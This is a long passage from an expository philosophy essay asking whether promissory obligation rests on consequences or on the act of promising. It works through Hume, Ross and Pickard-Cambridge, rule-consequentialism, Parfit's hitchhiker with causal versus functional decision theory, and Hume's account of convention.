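# Do promises bind because of what follows, or because they were made?

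## What a promise does, and what it would mean to explain it by the future

To promise is to undertake to another person to do something, and normally to acquire a duty to do it. Philosophers call the person who makes the promise the promisor, the person who receives it the promisee, and the duty a promissory obligation. Contracts, treaties, oaths and vows are closely related to promises, so the topic matters in law and politics as well as ethics. Hardly anyone disputes that people ought to keep their promises, but why promises bind is much less settled. Answers go back to Aristotle, who treated keeping agreements as part of the virtue of justice, and continue through Aquinas, Hobbes and Hume to the large modern literature surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). Much of the disagreement is about whether the duty comes from what will happen if the promisor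 keeps or breaks her word, or from the fact that she gave it.

### An ordinary promise

On Tuesday Ana promises Ben to take his letters to his sister on Friday. On Friday a neighbour asks Ana to help sort books for a school sale, and Ana can see that spending the afternoon there would do slightly more good overall than taking the letters across town that day. She cannot do both. Most people would say that she should take the letters.

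Ana has a duty to carry Ben's letters only because she chose to take it on, whereas she has a duty not to injure him whether she likes it or not. It is not always clear, though, what counts as taking on a duty freely. Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), points out that a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee must pay it, whereas people think quite differently of a promise to a robber, although fear moves the promisor in both cases. Whether a promise binds also does not depend entirely on what the promisor privately intends. Ana is still bound if she secretly meant to stay at home, but not if she was plainly joking or did not know what the words meant.

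The duty is also owed to a particular person. Ana owes the delivery to Ben, not to his sister, even if his sister will enjoy the letters. Wallace (2005), in *Promises*, says the promisee has a privileged ground for complaint when the promisor fails. Most theories also hold that a promise binds only if the promisee has accepted it, or at least has not turned it down.

Ben can also end the duty. If he rings on Thursday and tells Ana not to bother, she is free. Philosophers call this release, and nobody else can release her by giving permission. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described the promisee as having temporary authority over the promisor's will in one specific matter. Hobbes had already argued that whoever can bind can also release, so a person bound only to himself is not bound. That makes promises to oneself hard to understand,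 and philosophers still argue about them.

Finally, other considerations can outweigh the duty. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) thinks he would be justified in breaking a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if he could prevent a serious accident by doing so. He calls the duty to keep a promise a prima facie duty, meaning that it would settle what to do if no other moral consideration applied. Many philosophers now call such a duty "pro tanto". So asking whether Ana is bound to take the letters means asking whether her promise gives her any such duty, even one that other considerations outweigh.

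A promise is therefore weaker than an absolute commitment, but much firmer than a plan. In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, Liberman (2020) describes someone who says she promises to come to a friend's show, then adds that she may change her mind if she gets a better offer. That hardly sounds like a promise. If Ana had only told Ben that she intended to pass his sister's house on Friday, the book sale would have been a good reason to do something else. Having promised, she cannot drop the letters for something only slightly better.

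The details are messier than this sketch, and some of them will matter later. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, collect cases in which the strength and content of the duty shift with the circumstances:

- A promise to look after a friend's horse binds more strongly than a promise to look after her pot of thyme.
- A violinist has promised her neighbour not to play on Sundays, and her duty weakens as the neighbour goes deaf.
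- A woman promises to wear a red jacket so that a friend can find her in a crowd; she may generally wear an equally visible yellow one if she tells him in time.
- A father who promised his children to give up tobacco, and then smoked at a party, owes them an apology and must also go on not smoking.

These cases concern how promises work and leave open why they bind, two questions that Riedener and Schwind keep apart. Still, a theory of why promises bind has to fit such cases, and they point to different answers. The case of the deaf neighbour suggests that the duty depends on the good that keeping the promise would do. Ben's power of release is harder to explain that way, because he can cancel the duty even if the delivery would still do his sister good.

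### Hume's puzzle

The oddest thing about promises is how the duty arises. Many duties follow from what people choose to do. If Ana deliberately scratches Ben's car, she owes him the repair, but the damage explains that duty. When she makes a promise, she seems to create the duty directly. She had no duty about the letters on Monday, but she had one after she spoke a sentence on Tuesday.

Hume gave this puzzle its classic form by asking which act of the mind the words "I promise" could express. He argues that it cannot be a resolution to do the thing, because a mere resolution never obliges anyone, or a desire to do it, because people can promise with open reluctance. Nor can the promisor be willing the promised action, because a promise concerns the future and the will moves only present actions. The only remaining possibility is that the promisor wills the obligation, which Hume thinks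 is absurd. On his theory of morals, people have a duty to do something when its neglect displeases us in a particular way, so a new duty requires a new sentiment, and nobody can produce a sentiment by deciding to have it.

Hume has a further argument for readers who think morality consists in relations that reason can discover. On their view, a new duty would require a new relation between things, yet a promise supposedly creates a duty "without the least change in any part of the universe". If someone answers that the act of will is itself the new thing, Hume replies that the will then has nothing to aim at except itself. To will the obligation is to will a new relation, but that relation consists in a new act of will, which again needs an obligation to aim at, and so on without end.

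This is why Hume compared promising to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ. There too "a certain form of words, along with a certain intention" changes what a thing is. Hume knew the likeness was imperfect, because theologians held that a priest who secretly withholds his intention invalidates the sacrament, while a promisor who secretly withholds his is still bound. He took this difference as a sign that people invented promising for the convenience of society.

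How much trouble the puzzle causes depends on which premises one grants. Anyone who rejects Hume's account of moral judgment can reject the argument from sentiments. The remark about the universe is too strong as a description of an ordinary promise. Ben heard Ana, and he now expects the letters to arrive. He may have told his sister so, and he has not gone to the post office. Those are changes in the universe, and on some accounts the duty comes from them. Hart, by contrast, thought that creating duties by choice looks mysterious only to people who have missed how closely rights and obligations are connected with who gets to decide. When Ana made her promise on Tuesday, the right to decide this one matter about her Friday afternoon passed from her to Ben. Hume would presumably ask what makes such a transfer possible.

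### Looking forward and looking back

A forward-looking reason is a reason to act based on what the act will bring about or prevent. Ana has several such reasons to go: the sister will have her letters, Ben will not be annoyed, and he will go on trusting her. A backward-looking reason is based on something that has already happened, whatever follows from the act. Ana's promise on Tuesday seems to be a backward-looking reason.

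Ross thought that ordinary people plainly treat having promised as a reason in itself. The plain man who keeps a promise because he ought to, he wrote, "thinks in fact much more of the past than of the future". This is a believable account of what people think about, but it does not settle much about why promises bind. A driver who stops at a red light thinks about the light and not about collisions, but the point of stopping is to avoid collisions. Similarly, "I promised" might be shorthand for a reason that concerns the future.

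A past event can bear on a decision through its effects or in its own right. Ana's promise on Tuesday caused Ben's expectation, so it helps explain why he will be disappointed on Friday evening if she sorts books instead. If the promise matters only through its effects, her reason is still forward-looking. The promise is a backward-looking reason in the strict sense only if it would still count when we hold all those effects fixed and change only the past.

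A state is a description of the world at one moment, including what people then believe. A history is the whole sequence of states and acts up to a moment. Two different histories could lead to the same Friday morning. In one, Ana promised on Tuesday. In the other, she only said she would think about it, but by Friday both she and Ben sincerely misremember this as a promise, and no other trace of the difference remains. Ben expects the letters just as firmly in both cases and would be just as let down without them. Anyone who explains the duty wholly by what is still to come must say that Ana has the same duty in both cases. A utility over future states, which ranks her options only by the states that follow, would also give the same ranking in both. Anyone who thinks the promise itself counts can say that in the second history Ana wrongly believes she has a promissory obligation.

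A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it may meet. "Do whatever will do the most good today" is one policy, and "keep your promises unless the consequences would be grave, and otherwise do the most good" is another. A person can choose a policy by its consequences, just as she can choose a single act, and the two choices may conflict. One delivery may do slightly less good than one afternoon of sorting books. But Ana would not necessarily do more good over the years by dropping her errands whenever that is so, since Ben might never have given his letters to someone who did that.

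### Three questions about promises

"Why keep promises?" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

It can be a question about why people in fact keep their promises, which is a matter for psychology and economics. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, sets out to test two explanations experimentally: that people want to keep their word as such, and that they dislike falling short of the payoffs others expect from them. Neither explanation, if right, would show what people ought to do. Ana might carry the letters only because she fears Ben's temper, but she would be just as bound if he were mild.

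The question can also be why it is good that the institution of promising exists, and nearly everyone answers that by appealing to its consequences. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, insisted on separating this question from the justification of a single act, using punishment as his first example. If a boy asks his father why J went to jail, the answer is that J robbed a bank. If he asks why people put others in jail at all, the answer is that it protects society. The judge can therefore look to the past and the legislator to the future without contradicting each other. Rawls thought that promising works in the same way. He wrote of the individual case, "The promisor is bound because he promised." The practice itself is justified because it lets people fix their future actions and coordinate their plans in advance, which it can do only if it denies promisors the general excuse that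 breaking the promise was best on the whole.

MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Rawls, "Two Concepts of Rules"* (2009) sets the backward-looking answer ("He promised he would") beside the forward-looking one about good consequences, then raises a doubt about whether the two questions really differ in kind. Someone who knows that J robbed the bank and accepts the practice of jailing robbers can apparently still ask whether to jail J. Likewise, Ana may agree that promising is a fine institution and still wonder about the book sale.

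Philosophers who hold that promises bind by themselves usually also explain why promising is valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz holds that the power to promise gives people more control over their lives and makes cooperation easier. David Owens holds that people often want the authority to decide what someone else will do, and want it for its own sake, apart from any help it gives with prediction or planning. Neither claim implies that Ana's duty on Friday consists in those benefits. Showing that promising is useful does not yet show that its usefulness is what makes it wrong for her to stay away.

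The remaining question is what makes it wrong to break a promise. The duty to keep a promise reduces to the future if expectations, trust and other effects still to come explain it fully. They would have to explain why Ana has a duty at all, why she owes it to Ben in particular, why Ben can cancel it, and why it holds even when she could make slightly better use of her afternoon. The dispute is about whether this explanation is complete, so one can accept that Ben's disappointment is a reason to take him seriously and still reject the reduction. The explanation could be incomplete because a duty remains in some case where no such effects are to come, or because the effects are real but too slight to account for a duty of that strength.

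Ross warned against assuming in advance that a reduction must be possible. On his list some duties rest on a person's own earlier acts, such as promises and wrongs that call for repair, others on services received, and others on the good that one can do. He saw no reason to expect that every duty has the same ground. That is fair as a warning, though it does not show that the reduction fails. One has to look at what each account says makes the breach wrong. There are four main families:

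- On the view that looks to results, as Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, states it, people ought to keep their promises because, and only so far as, doing so leads to better results than not doing so.
- On the practice account, which Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, outlines, the promisor has a duty to abide by the rules of a social practice, whether because the practice benefits people or because fairness requires it.
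- On the expectation account, the promisor has led the promisee to expect, rely or trust, and wrongs that person directly by letting him down.
- On the view that the act of promising is itself the reason, the promisor has a normative power, which is an ability to create or cancel a duty by declaring that one does so, and she uses it when she promises.

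## Keeping promises for their results, one act at a time or as a policy

Someone who keeps promises for their results can judge each act by its results or choose a policy by its results. The two approaches may give different answers about what Ana should do on Friday. Judging one act at a time is simpler.

### Adding up the costs of a breach

Act-consequentialists hold that the right act is the available act with the best results. Act-utilitarians, the best-known of them, measure results by the happiness or welfare of everyone affected. Promises have no special place in this view, so what Ana said on Tuesday matters on Friday only because of what it has changed, above all what Ben expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jeremy Bentham, Henry Sidgwick, Jan Narveson and Peter Singer among those who have offered or defended such an account.

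Suppose Ana goes to the sale. The sister does not get her letters, which would be a loss even if nobody had promised anything. The other harms arise only because of the promise. Ben is disappointed, and the plans he made around the delivery are wasted. He will trust Ana less, so she will find it harder to make useful arrangements with him. Anyone who hears the story also has a little less reason to rely on promises in general.

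In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick explained the harm of breaking a promise mainly by its effect on reliance. He thought every disappointed expectation was an evil, and a greater one the more secure the person had felt, because it is then a greater shock to their reliance on people generally. If everybody regards the expectation as normal and reasonable, the shock reaches everyone who learns of the disappointment, and Sidgwick thought this made the evil many times greater. He concluded that in ordinary cases hardly any advantage can make up for the harm of breaking a definite undertaking.

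So an act-utilitarian need not be casual about promises. The account can also explain some of the exceptions that ordinary morality allows. Sidgwick observed that if circumstances have changed a great deal since a promise was made, the expectations that breaking it would disappoint are no longer the ones it created. The account could also help explain Hume's contrast between the surgeon and the robber. Surgeons will operate more if they can rely on their patients' promises, but people would also use fraud and unlawful force more if they could rely on promises extracted by those means.

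For reasons like these, Sidgwick held that a promisor breaches her duty by disappointing expectations she voluntarily raised, and that the duty does not rest on her having said she would do something. He added that people who see this become less inclined to treat the duty as absolute, because it then seems to depend on how much harm the disappointment does.

D. H. Hodgson raised a difficulty about where the expectations come from. Suppose Ben knows that Ana is a perfectly consistent act-utilitarian, who on Friday will do whatever then looks best and will give her promise no weight of its own. From her promise he can learn, at most, what she intends now. He therefore has little reason to expect the letters to arrive, so he will feel little disappointment if they don't, and she has little reason to go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodgson and others concluded that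 people who knew each other to be like this could not get promising started, or keep it going. This is less of a problem for real act-utilitarians, because they live among people who trust promises on other grounds. But the harms of a breach, on which the act-by-act view relies entirely to explain why promises should be kept, seem to depend on most people not holding that view.

### 1,000 units against 1,001

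Ross's objection applies even when promisees are as trusting as they ordinarily are. In his example, someone has promised A a benefit containing 1,000 units of good. By doing something else, he could produce 1,001 units for B, to whom he has promised nothing, and all the other consequences are equally good. Ross did not believe that anyone can measure good so exactly, but his example only requires that good come in definite amounts, so that one amount can be very slightly larger than another. If the right act is always the one with the best results, the promisor must break his promise for one extra unit. Ross thought this was plainly wrong because "a promise is a promise", and that only a much greater difference would justify the breach.

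In a less famous version, the extra unit goes to A himself. The promisor could do A slightly more good by doing something other than the service he promised, but Ross still thinks he should perform the service. This version rules out an easy explanation of the first one, that it seems unfair to take something from A to give it to B. Here, breaking the promise would leave A slightly better off, and he would lose only what he had been counting on.

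Utilitarians reply that the sum is incomplete. Keeping a promise slightly strengthens people's confidence in one another and breaking one slightly weakens it, so the other consequences are never equal. Ross himself put this reply into algebra. If keeping the promise adds x units of good through greater confidence, and breaking it destroys y units, the totals are 1,000 + x for keeping and 1,001 − y for breaking. Keeping the promise produces more good if x + y is greater than 1.

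He answered by changing the example. Some amount of good must be large enough to exceed x and y together by a small amount, z. If the immediate good of the other act is 1,000 + x + y + z, then breaking the promise yields 1,000 + x + z after subtracting the lost confidence, which is z more than keeping it. If x is 20, y is 30 and z is 1, the other act does 1,051 units of immediate good. Breaking the promise then yields 1,021 and keeping it yields 1,020, so the act-utilitarian must again recommend breaking a promise for a single extra unit of good.

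This works against any finite list of side effects, since one can always raise the value of the other act until it comes out one unit ahead. But it weakens the example a little, because the reader now has to judge a case in which the other act directly does 1,051 units of good and the sum already covers all the damage to trust. Readers will find it hard to be sure that their reluctance to break the promise isn't just the usual worry about trust, which people can't stop feeling merely because an example stipulates it away. Ross also suspected that utilitarians greatly exaggerate the effect of a single breach on general confidence, and he pointed to promises between two dying men, where a breach could have no such effect.

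### Ross and Pickard-Cambridge

W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who believed that producing the most good is the only principle of duty, attacked Ross in a series of articles in the journal *Mind* in 1932. Ross replied in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939).

Pickard-Cambridge thought it misleading to consider one breach in a society that disapproves of breaches. He asked what would happen if people instead openly admired breaking a promise as shrewd, and predicted that many would imitate it and credit would collapse within six months. Ross agreed but thought this was irrelevant, because a utilitarian deciding whether to break one promise has to look at the probable effects of breaking that promise, and a single breach rarely makes the public approve of breaches. Sometimes it does the opposite. Ross thought that Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality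 in 1914 had strengthened impartial observers' belief that states should keep treaties, an effect that a utilitarian would have to count in the violation's favor.

Pickard-Cambridge had a stronger argument from the promisee's feelings. He separated the "objective" good of the promised service from the "subjective" good of getting what one expected, and divided the losses in the same way. Say keeping the promise gives the promisee 1,000 units of objective good, and the alternative gives somebody else 1,002. If keeping it also brings the promisee more than one unit of gratification, and breaking it more than one unit of disappointment, then keeping it produces the better result overall. Ross doubted the gratification, because people usually enjoy an unexpected benefit more than one they were counting on, but he conceded that disappointment could make breaking the promise the worse choice.

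Ross would not concede that it accounts for the whole duty. A foreigner might claim to understand English perfectly and yet mistake an idiom for a promise, through no fault of the speaker's. If the speaker then doesn't do what he expects, he will be just as disappointed as if the promise had been real. Ross thought the speaker might well want to spare him that disappointment, but out of kindness, not because he thought he was bound. The example removes the promise but keeps the disappointment the same. That makes it more convincing than the arithmetic, where one can always suspect that some consequence has been left out.

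Pickard-Cambridge offered his own examples against the view that promises bind simply because they were made. In one, a vicar asks a parishioner to send his piano to the parish hall on Thursday afternoon, and the parishioner promises without conditions. He then learns that the vicar wanted it for a concert that has been cancelled. On the view in question, it seems he must still send the piano. Ross answered that both men had understood the promise to depend on the piano's being of some use. That seems right, but not every condition can be read into a promise. In another example, a musician has promised to put a new string on a friend's violin, but falls ill and is in such pain that he can hardly move. Pickard-Cambridge thought him free of the obligation. Ross readily accepted that neither man had foreseen this when the promise was made. But if the musician is free whenever his pain would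 exceed his friend's loss, then everyone who promises is saying that he will act only if doing so would burden him less than going without would burden the promisee. Ross said people would want to know whether they were getting an ordinary promise or "a Pickard-Cambridge promise".

Pickard-Cambridge also pressed Ross on how strong the duty is. If the act of promising creates it, he asked, why don't all promises bind equally? Everyone takes a promise to come to dinner more seriously than a promise to drop in at a large reception. Ross answered that a promised benefit is n times as binding as an exactly similar unpromised one, where n is always greater than 1 and is much greater when the promise is very explicit. The promisor should therefore break his word only if the unpromised benefit is more than n times as great. Ross declined to give n a definite value, but if it were 2 and the promised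 benefit were worth 1,000 units, the alternative would have to be worth more than 2,000. A utilitarian who puts the side effects of the breach at 50 units would break the promise for anything above 1,050, or above 1,000 if there were no side effects. Ross's threshold would be 2,000 in either case.

It would not stay there in every case, though. Ross thought that a recent or emphatic promise binds more strongly because it makes the promisor more aware of the promise and the promisee more expectant. So expectations affect the size of n even for him.

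### Counting the breach itself as a bad result

A consequentialist can also correct Ross's sum. Orsi (2012), in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, points out that if breaking a promise is bad in itself, apart from its motives and effects, that badness must be counted too. Breaking the promise then yields 1,001 units minus the badness of the breach, so keeping it is better if that badness is greater than one unit.

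Ross's algebra is much less effective against this reply. If b is the badness of the breach, one can again raise the good of the other act, this time to 1,000 + b + 1, and the consequentialist will again recommend the breach. But if b is large, the other act does much more good than keeping the promise, and Ross agreed that this can justify breaking it. In fact, the two theories never disagree if the badness of a breach is always (n − 1) times the promised benefit. Breaking the promise then comes out ahead exactly when the other act does more than n times as much good, which is Ross's own rule. The two sides would agree about what Ana should do on Friday and disagree only about why.

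Ross denied that right acts have any value of their own. When a man pays a debt he ought to pay, Ross held, the payment itself adds nothing to the sum of values in the universe, and any intrinsic value comes from the man's motive. Orsi finds the arguments for this weak. In *The Right and the Good*, for instance, Ross treats the result of an act as part of the act. On his view, someone who has promised to return a book must make sure his friend actually gets it, and posting it carefully is not enough. If results are parts of acts and some results are good, it is odd to insist that no act could be good in itself. Oliver Johnson went further and held that keeping promises is itself good. As Skelton explains in *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, this allowed Johnson to recognise duties to keep promises when doing so produces none of the goods on Ross's list, which were virtue, knowledge, pleasure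 and justice.

I think the proposal is coherent but explains less than it first appears to, for two reasons. First, if breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, its badness cannot also be what makes it wrong. Ross made a related complaint against Georg Katkov, who had defined "better" as what it is right to prefer. On that definition, telling someone to choose the better option is close to telling them that it is right to prefer what it is right to prefer. Second, Orsi advises consequentialists to rest the badness of the act on intuition and not to construct complicated theories of where it comes from. That is reasonable, but then Ross can rest the duty to keep promises on intuition too.

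If each breach is bad, then fewer breaches are normally better, so the proposal also implies that Ana ought to break her promise to Ben whenever that would stop two strangers from breaking equally serious promises to each other. Hardly anybody believes this. A consequentialist can reply that Ana's own breach counts for more in her sum than other people's breaches do. But then people no longer share a single ranking of results, and the extra weight on Ana's breach looks a lot like her duty to Ben, described differently. Part of the sum would also depend on what she said on Tuesday, whatever Ben now expects.

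### From single acts to rules

Pickard-Cambridge's question about what would happen if everyone accepted promise-breaking is a good way to judge a rule, though not a single breach. Rule-consequentialists judge acts by rules, which they evaluate by their results. Rawls's early defence of promising took this approach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker among its other defenders. In Hooker's version, from *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong if it violates the set of rules whose acceptance by nearly everyone in each new generation would have the best expected results. "Keep your promises unless you would prevent a disaster by breaking them" does better on this test than "Keep your promises unless you could do slightly more good", because nobody could make plans that relied on promises of the second sort. So Ana should take the letters,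 even if breaking her promise would do one extra unit of good.

David Lyons argued in 1965 that the policy view collapses into the act-by-act view. If breaking the rule would do more good on some occasion, a rule with an exception for such occasions seems to have better results than the rule without it. If we go on adding exceptions, we end up with a rule to keep promises except when breaking them would do more good, which is the act-utilitarian view.

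Hooker can answer that the effort of teaching a rule and the mistakes people make in applying it count against it. A rule with many exceptions is hard to learn and easy to bend in one's own favour. Hodgson's argument also supports Hooker. Even people who never miscalculated would lose something by accepting Lyons's perfected rule, because their promises would no longer give anyone much assurance.

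### Parfit's hitchhiker

A person can also choose a policy because she expects it to benefit her, whatever rules other people accept. Derek Parfit described a case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car has broken down in the desert, and the only driver to come by will want a reward for rescuing her. She is carrying no money, so she can only promise to pay later, and she cannot lie convincingly. In the version in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki page on the online rationality forum LessWrong, both people are perfectly selfish, the payment is $100, and the driver is extremely good at reading faces.

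Let rescue be worth 1,000,000 to the traveller, let staying in the desert be worth 0, and let the payment cost her 100. The driver takes her only if he predicts that she will pay, and his prediction is correct with probability p. If her policy is to pay, he takes her with probability p and she ends up with 999,900. If her policy is to refuse, he takes her only when he makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − p, and she then keeps the full 1,000,000. The expected values are:

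- for a policy of paying, 999,900 × p
- for a policy of refusing, 1,000,000 × (1 − p)

Paying is the better policy when 999,900p is greater than 1,000,000 − 1,000,000p, which means p must be greater than 1,000,000 / 1,999,900, or about 0.500025.

| Driver's accuracy p | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 499,950 | 500,000 |
| 0.500025 | about 499,975 | about 499,975 |
| 0.6 | 599,940 | 400,000 |
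| 0.99 | 989,901 | 10,000 |

If the driver decides by tossing a coin, he is right half the time, and it is slightly better to be someone who refuses to pay. Almost any skill at reading people makes paying the better policy. An online explainer, also called *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, makes the same point less formally, saying that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces is enough to raise the problem. For a rescue worth V and a payment of c, paying is the better policy when the driver's accuracy is above V / (2V − c). This threshold is barely above one half because the payment is tiny compared with the rescue. If the driver wanted 500,000, half the value of the rescue, he would have to be right more than two times in three.

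Now suppose the traveller has reached town. If she pays she has 999,900, and if she refuses she has 1,000,000. The driver's accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, because he has already acted on his prediction. If he cannot punish her and nobody else will hear about it, a selfish agent who decides afresh based on what will follow keeps the 100. But she can work this out in the desert, so she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and a driver who is good at reading faces leaves without her. She would willingly sign an enforceable contract to pay if someone offered her one.

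### Three arguments for paying in town

Several philosophers think that a rational traveller would pay even without the contract. David Gauthier argued in 1986 that people who keep their agreements, even when they would gain more by breaking them, can make bargains that people who always take the larger gain cannot, because others will trust only the first group. His later paper "Assure and Threaten" (1994) gives a test for individual assurances. Roughly, it is rational to honour an assurance if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never given it. The traveller who pays passes this test, because she has 999,900 and would have had nothing without her assurance. Someone who carries out a threat that has failed usually does not pass, because he ends up worse off than if he had never made it.

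In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen called the traveller's solution resolute choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and picks the best plan she would actually carry out, which in this case leaves her in the desert. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out because she adopted it, even though she would choose differently if she came to the later decision fresh.

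Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, change the way in which the traveller compares her options. Causal decision theorists ask which act would cause the best outcome. Functional decision theorists treat a decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would be best, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. In simplified notation, with V for the value of the outcome and x for what the agent has observed:

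- a causal decision theorist picks the act a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), x)
- a functional decision theorist picks the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

The "do" means that the agent imagines changing one thing, along with whatever depends on it, and holds the rest fixed. The causal theorist imagines changing only whether she pays. She is in town in both cases she imagines, so she refuses. The functional theorist imagines changing what her decision procedure recommends to someone who has reached town. The driver had a fairly accurate model of that procedure, so she imagines his prediction changing too. She therefore still compares 999,900p with 1,000,000(1 − p), and she pays. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) sets the problem up similarly, with one variable for the chance that the agent will pay and another for the driver's forecast of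 it, and finds that causal decision theorists always refuse.

It is odd for the traveller, standing in front of the cash machine, to give weight to a scenario in which she is dying in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their theory requires people to reason about what would follow if a mathematical function had an output other than its actual one, and that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. They regard the gap as technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Their main argument is that agents who follow the theory do better. Such agents get out of the desert without needing a contract.

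### Rule worship and rational irrationality

In "Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism" (1956), J. J. C. Smart gave the classic objection to following a policy even when breaking it would have better results. He asked why anyone who cares about good results, and knows that breaking the rule will produce them this time, should still obey it. He called such obedience superstitious rule-worship.

Hooker replies that rule-consequentialists can defend their theory without starting from an overriding commitment to maximising the good. They can argue that it fits our considered moral convictions and explains them by a single impartial principle. On that defence, they can consistently obey a rule even when breaking it would have better results. But this makes the theory less useful to anyone who hoped to explain promissory obligation entirely by the good that keeping promises does. Ana's reason for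 going on Friday is now that the best rule requires it, and the good results come from general acceptance of the rule.

Parfit agreed that it would be rational for the traveller to turn herself into someone who pays, but he denied that this makes it rational to pay. In an example he took from Thomas Schelling, an armed robber enters a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. What the man does under the drug's influence is irrational, even though it was rational to take it.

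The example refutes the general principle that it is always rational to act on a disposition it was rational to acquire. But I doubt it settles what the traveller should do. The drugged man's particular antics are by-products of a state that protects him, whereas paying is the very act the driver predicted, and that prediction got the traveller out of the desert.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some causal decision theorists agree with Parfit that a rational person may want to bind her later self, but they would rather call a way of deciding "rational" only if it does not advise people to abandon it. This dispute is partly about the word, but the substantive disagreement is over whether the traveller, when she decides in town, should treat her rescue as settled.

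### Where nobody can predict the policy

Even if it is rational to pay the driver, the reason may have little to do with the promise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker's choice with a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. They argue that this is exactly the same problem as paying the driver, and that the agent should leave the $1,000. But no one has made a promise about the boxes. They suggest that people may see the two cases differently because refusing to pay would betray someone who saved your life. They treat this betrayal as a possible source of distortion, but a theory of promising needs to explain it.

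A policy of paying also has better results only if the driver is perceptive. Suppose he cannot read faces and takes anyone who promises to pay, because he believes what people tell him. Payers and refusers then have the same chance of rescue, so refusing is better by 100. In general, a policy of paying is worthwhile only if payers are likelier than refusers to get a lift, by a factor of at least 1,000,000 / 999,900, or about 1.0001. The difference is easily that large if a suspicious driver studies the traveller's face, but not if the driver is trusting. Yet most people would think cheating the trusting driver at least as bad as cheating the suspicious one.

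Defenders of the policy can say that such drivers are rare and few people hide their character perfectly. If someone keeps her promises only when others can detect her intentions, they will usually find her out eventually. This is good advice about what sort of person to be, but it makes what the traveller owes the driver depend on how observant the driver is. It also helps less with Ana's promise, because she gets nothing from Ben in return. Even in an ordinary bargain, the other party may have to predict very accurately for the policy to benefit the promisor. If a deal is worth 10 to her and keeping her side of it costs her 9, the other party has to predict her correctly more than ten times in eleven.

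Rule-consequentialists handle the case of the trusting driver better. If everybody accepted a rule that allowed undetectable breaches, drivers would know this and stop trusting strangers, so the best rule forbids such breaches. The traveller therefore ought to pay. But her own payment does nothing to maintain that trust, since nobody would have found out if she had kept the money. It only moves 100 from her to the driver, and if she needs the money slightly more than he does, Smart would ask why she should pay.

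## The practice of promising as the source of the duty

A practice theorist can reply to Smart that the traveller's duty to pay comes from the shared practice of promising and from what she owes to the people who sustain it. She used this practice to get her lift. Drivers believe strangers' promises because strangers mostly keep them, even when it is inconvenient. The idea goes back to Hume, although most of the recent argument is about Rawls's version.

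### How Hume thought promising began

Hume had argued that nobody can create a duty simply by willing it, so he needed another explanation of why promises bind. He begins with the facts that people are mostly selfish, or generous only towards a few others, and that they often cannot exchange things at the same moment. The rules of property let them hand over a particular object that is present. But nobody can hand over a house twenty leagues away, ten unspecified bushels of corn, or a day's work, so one side has to go first and trust the other.

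Hume imagines two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each needs the other's help, but they don't like each other and neither counts on the other's gratitude. The farmer whose corn will be ripe tomorrow therefore leaves his neighbour to work alone today. The neighbour does the same to him tomorrow, and both lose their harvests.

Hume thinks moralists and politicians cannot make people less selfish, so any remedy has to work through selfishness. People learn to help someone they don't care about because they foresee that he will return the help to keep the exchange going. Such trade begins before anyone has made a promise. Friends still do each other favours without expecting anything back, so people invent a form of words to distinguish self-interested exchanges from these favours. Someone who uses it expresses a resolution to act and also accepts a penalty, that "of never being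 trusted again in case of failure". The penalty gives him a new motive to act, beyond those his resolution already expresses.

People don't first have to promise to honour these words, so the explanation isn't circular. A little experience of society teaches everyone what they stand to gain by honouring them. Once each person sees that the others have learned this too, he keeps his word because he is confident that they will keep theirs.

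Self-interest is therefore what Hume calls the first obligation to keep promises, but it gives a person a reason to keep one only if others are likely enough to hear of a breach. Suppose a man would gain 5 by breaking his word and lose 100 if people stopped trusting him. He has a selfish reason to keep it as long as the chance of their finding out is above one in twenty. In a village, the chance is easily that high. Pomona College's course page *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) points out that in a larger society most people will never know.

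Education, the efforts of politicians and concern for the public interest then also lead people to disapprove morally of promise-breaking itself, so that a man may be ashamed to cheat a stranger he will never meet again. People still find it hard to see how a form of words could matter so much, so they imagine a special act of mind, the willing of an obligation, and suppose that the duty comes from that. This is the absurd act of will in Hume's puzzle, a fiction that people use to make sense of a feeling they already have.

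If Ana were moved only by self-interest, her reason to deliver the letters would be to avoid losing people's trust. Once she has the moral sentiment, the fact that she promised will make her disapprove of staying away, even if nobody would hear about it. The usefulness of promising explains how she came to feel this way, but she need not think about that usefulness on Friday.

### Making promises possible and making them bind

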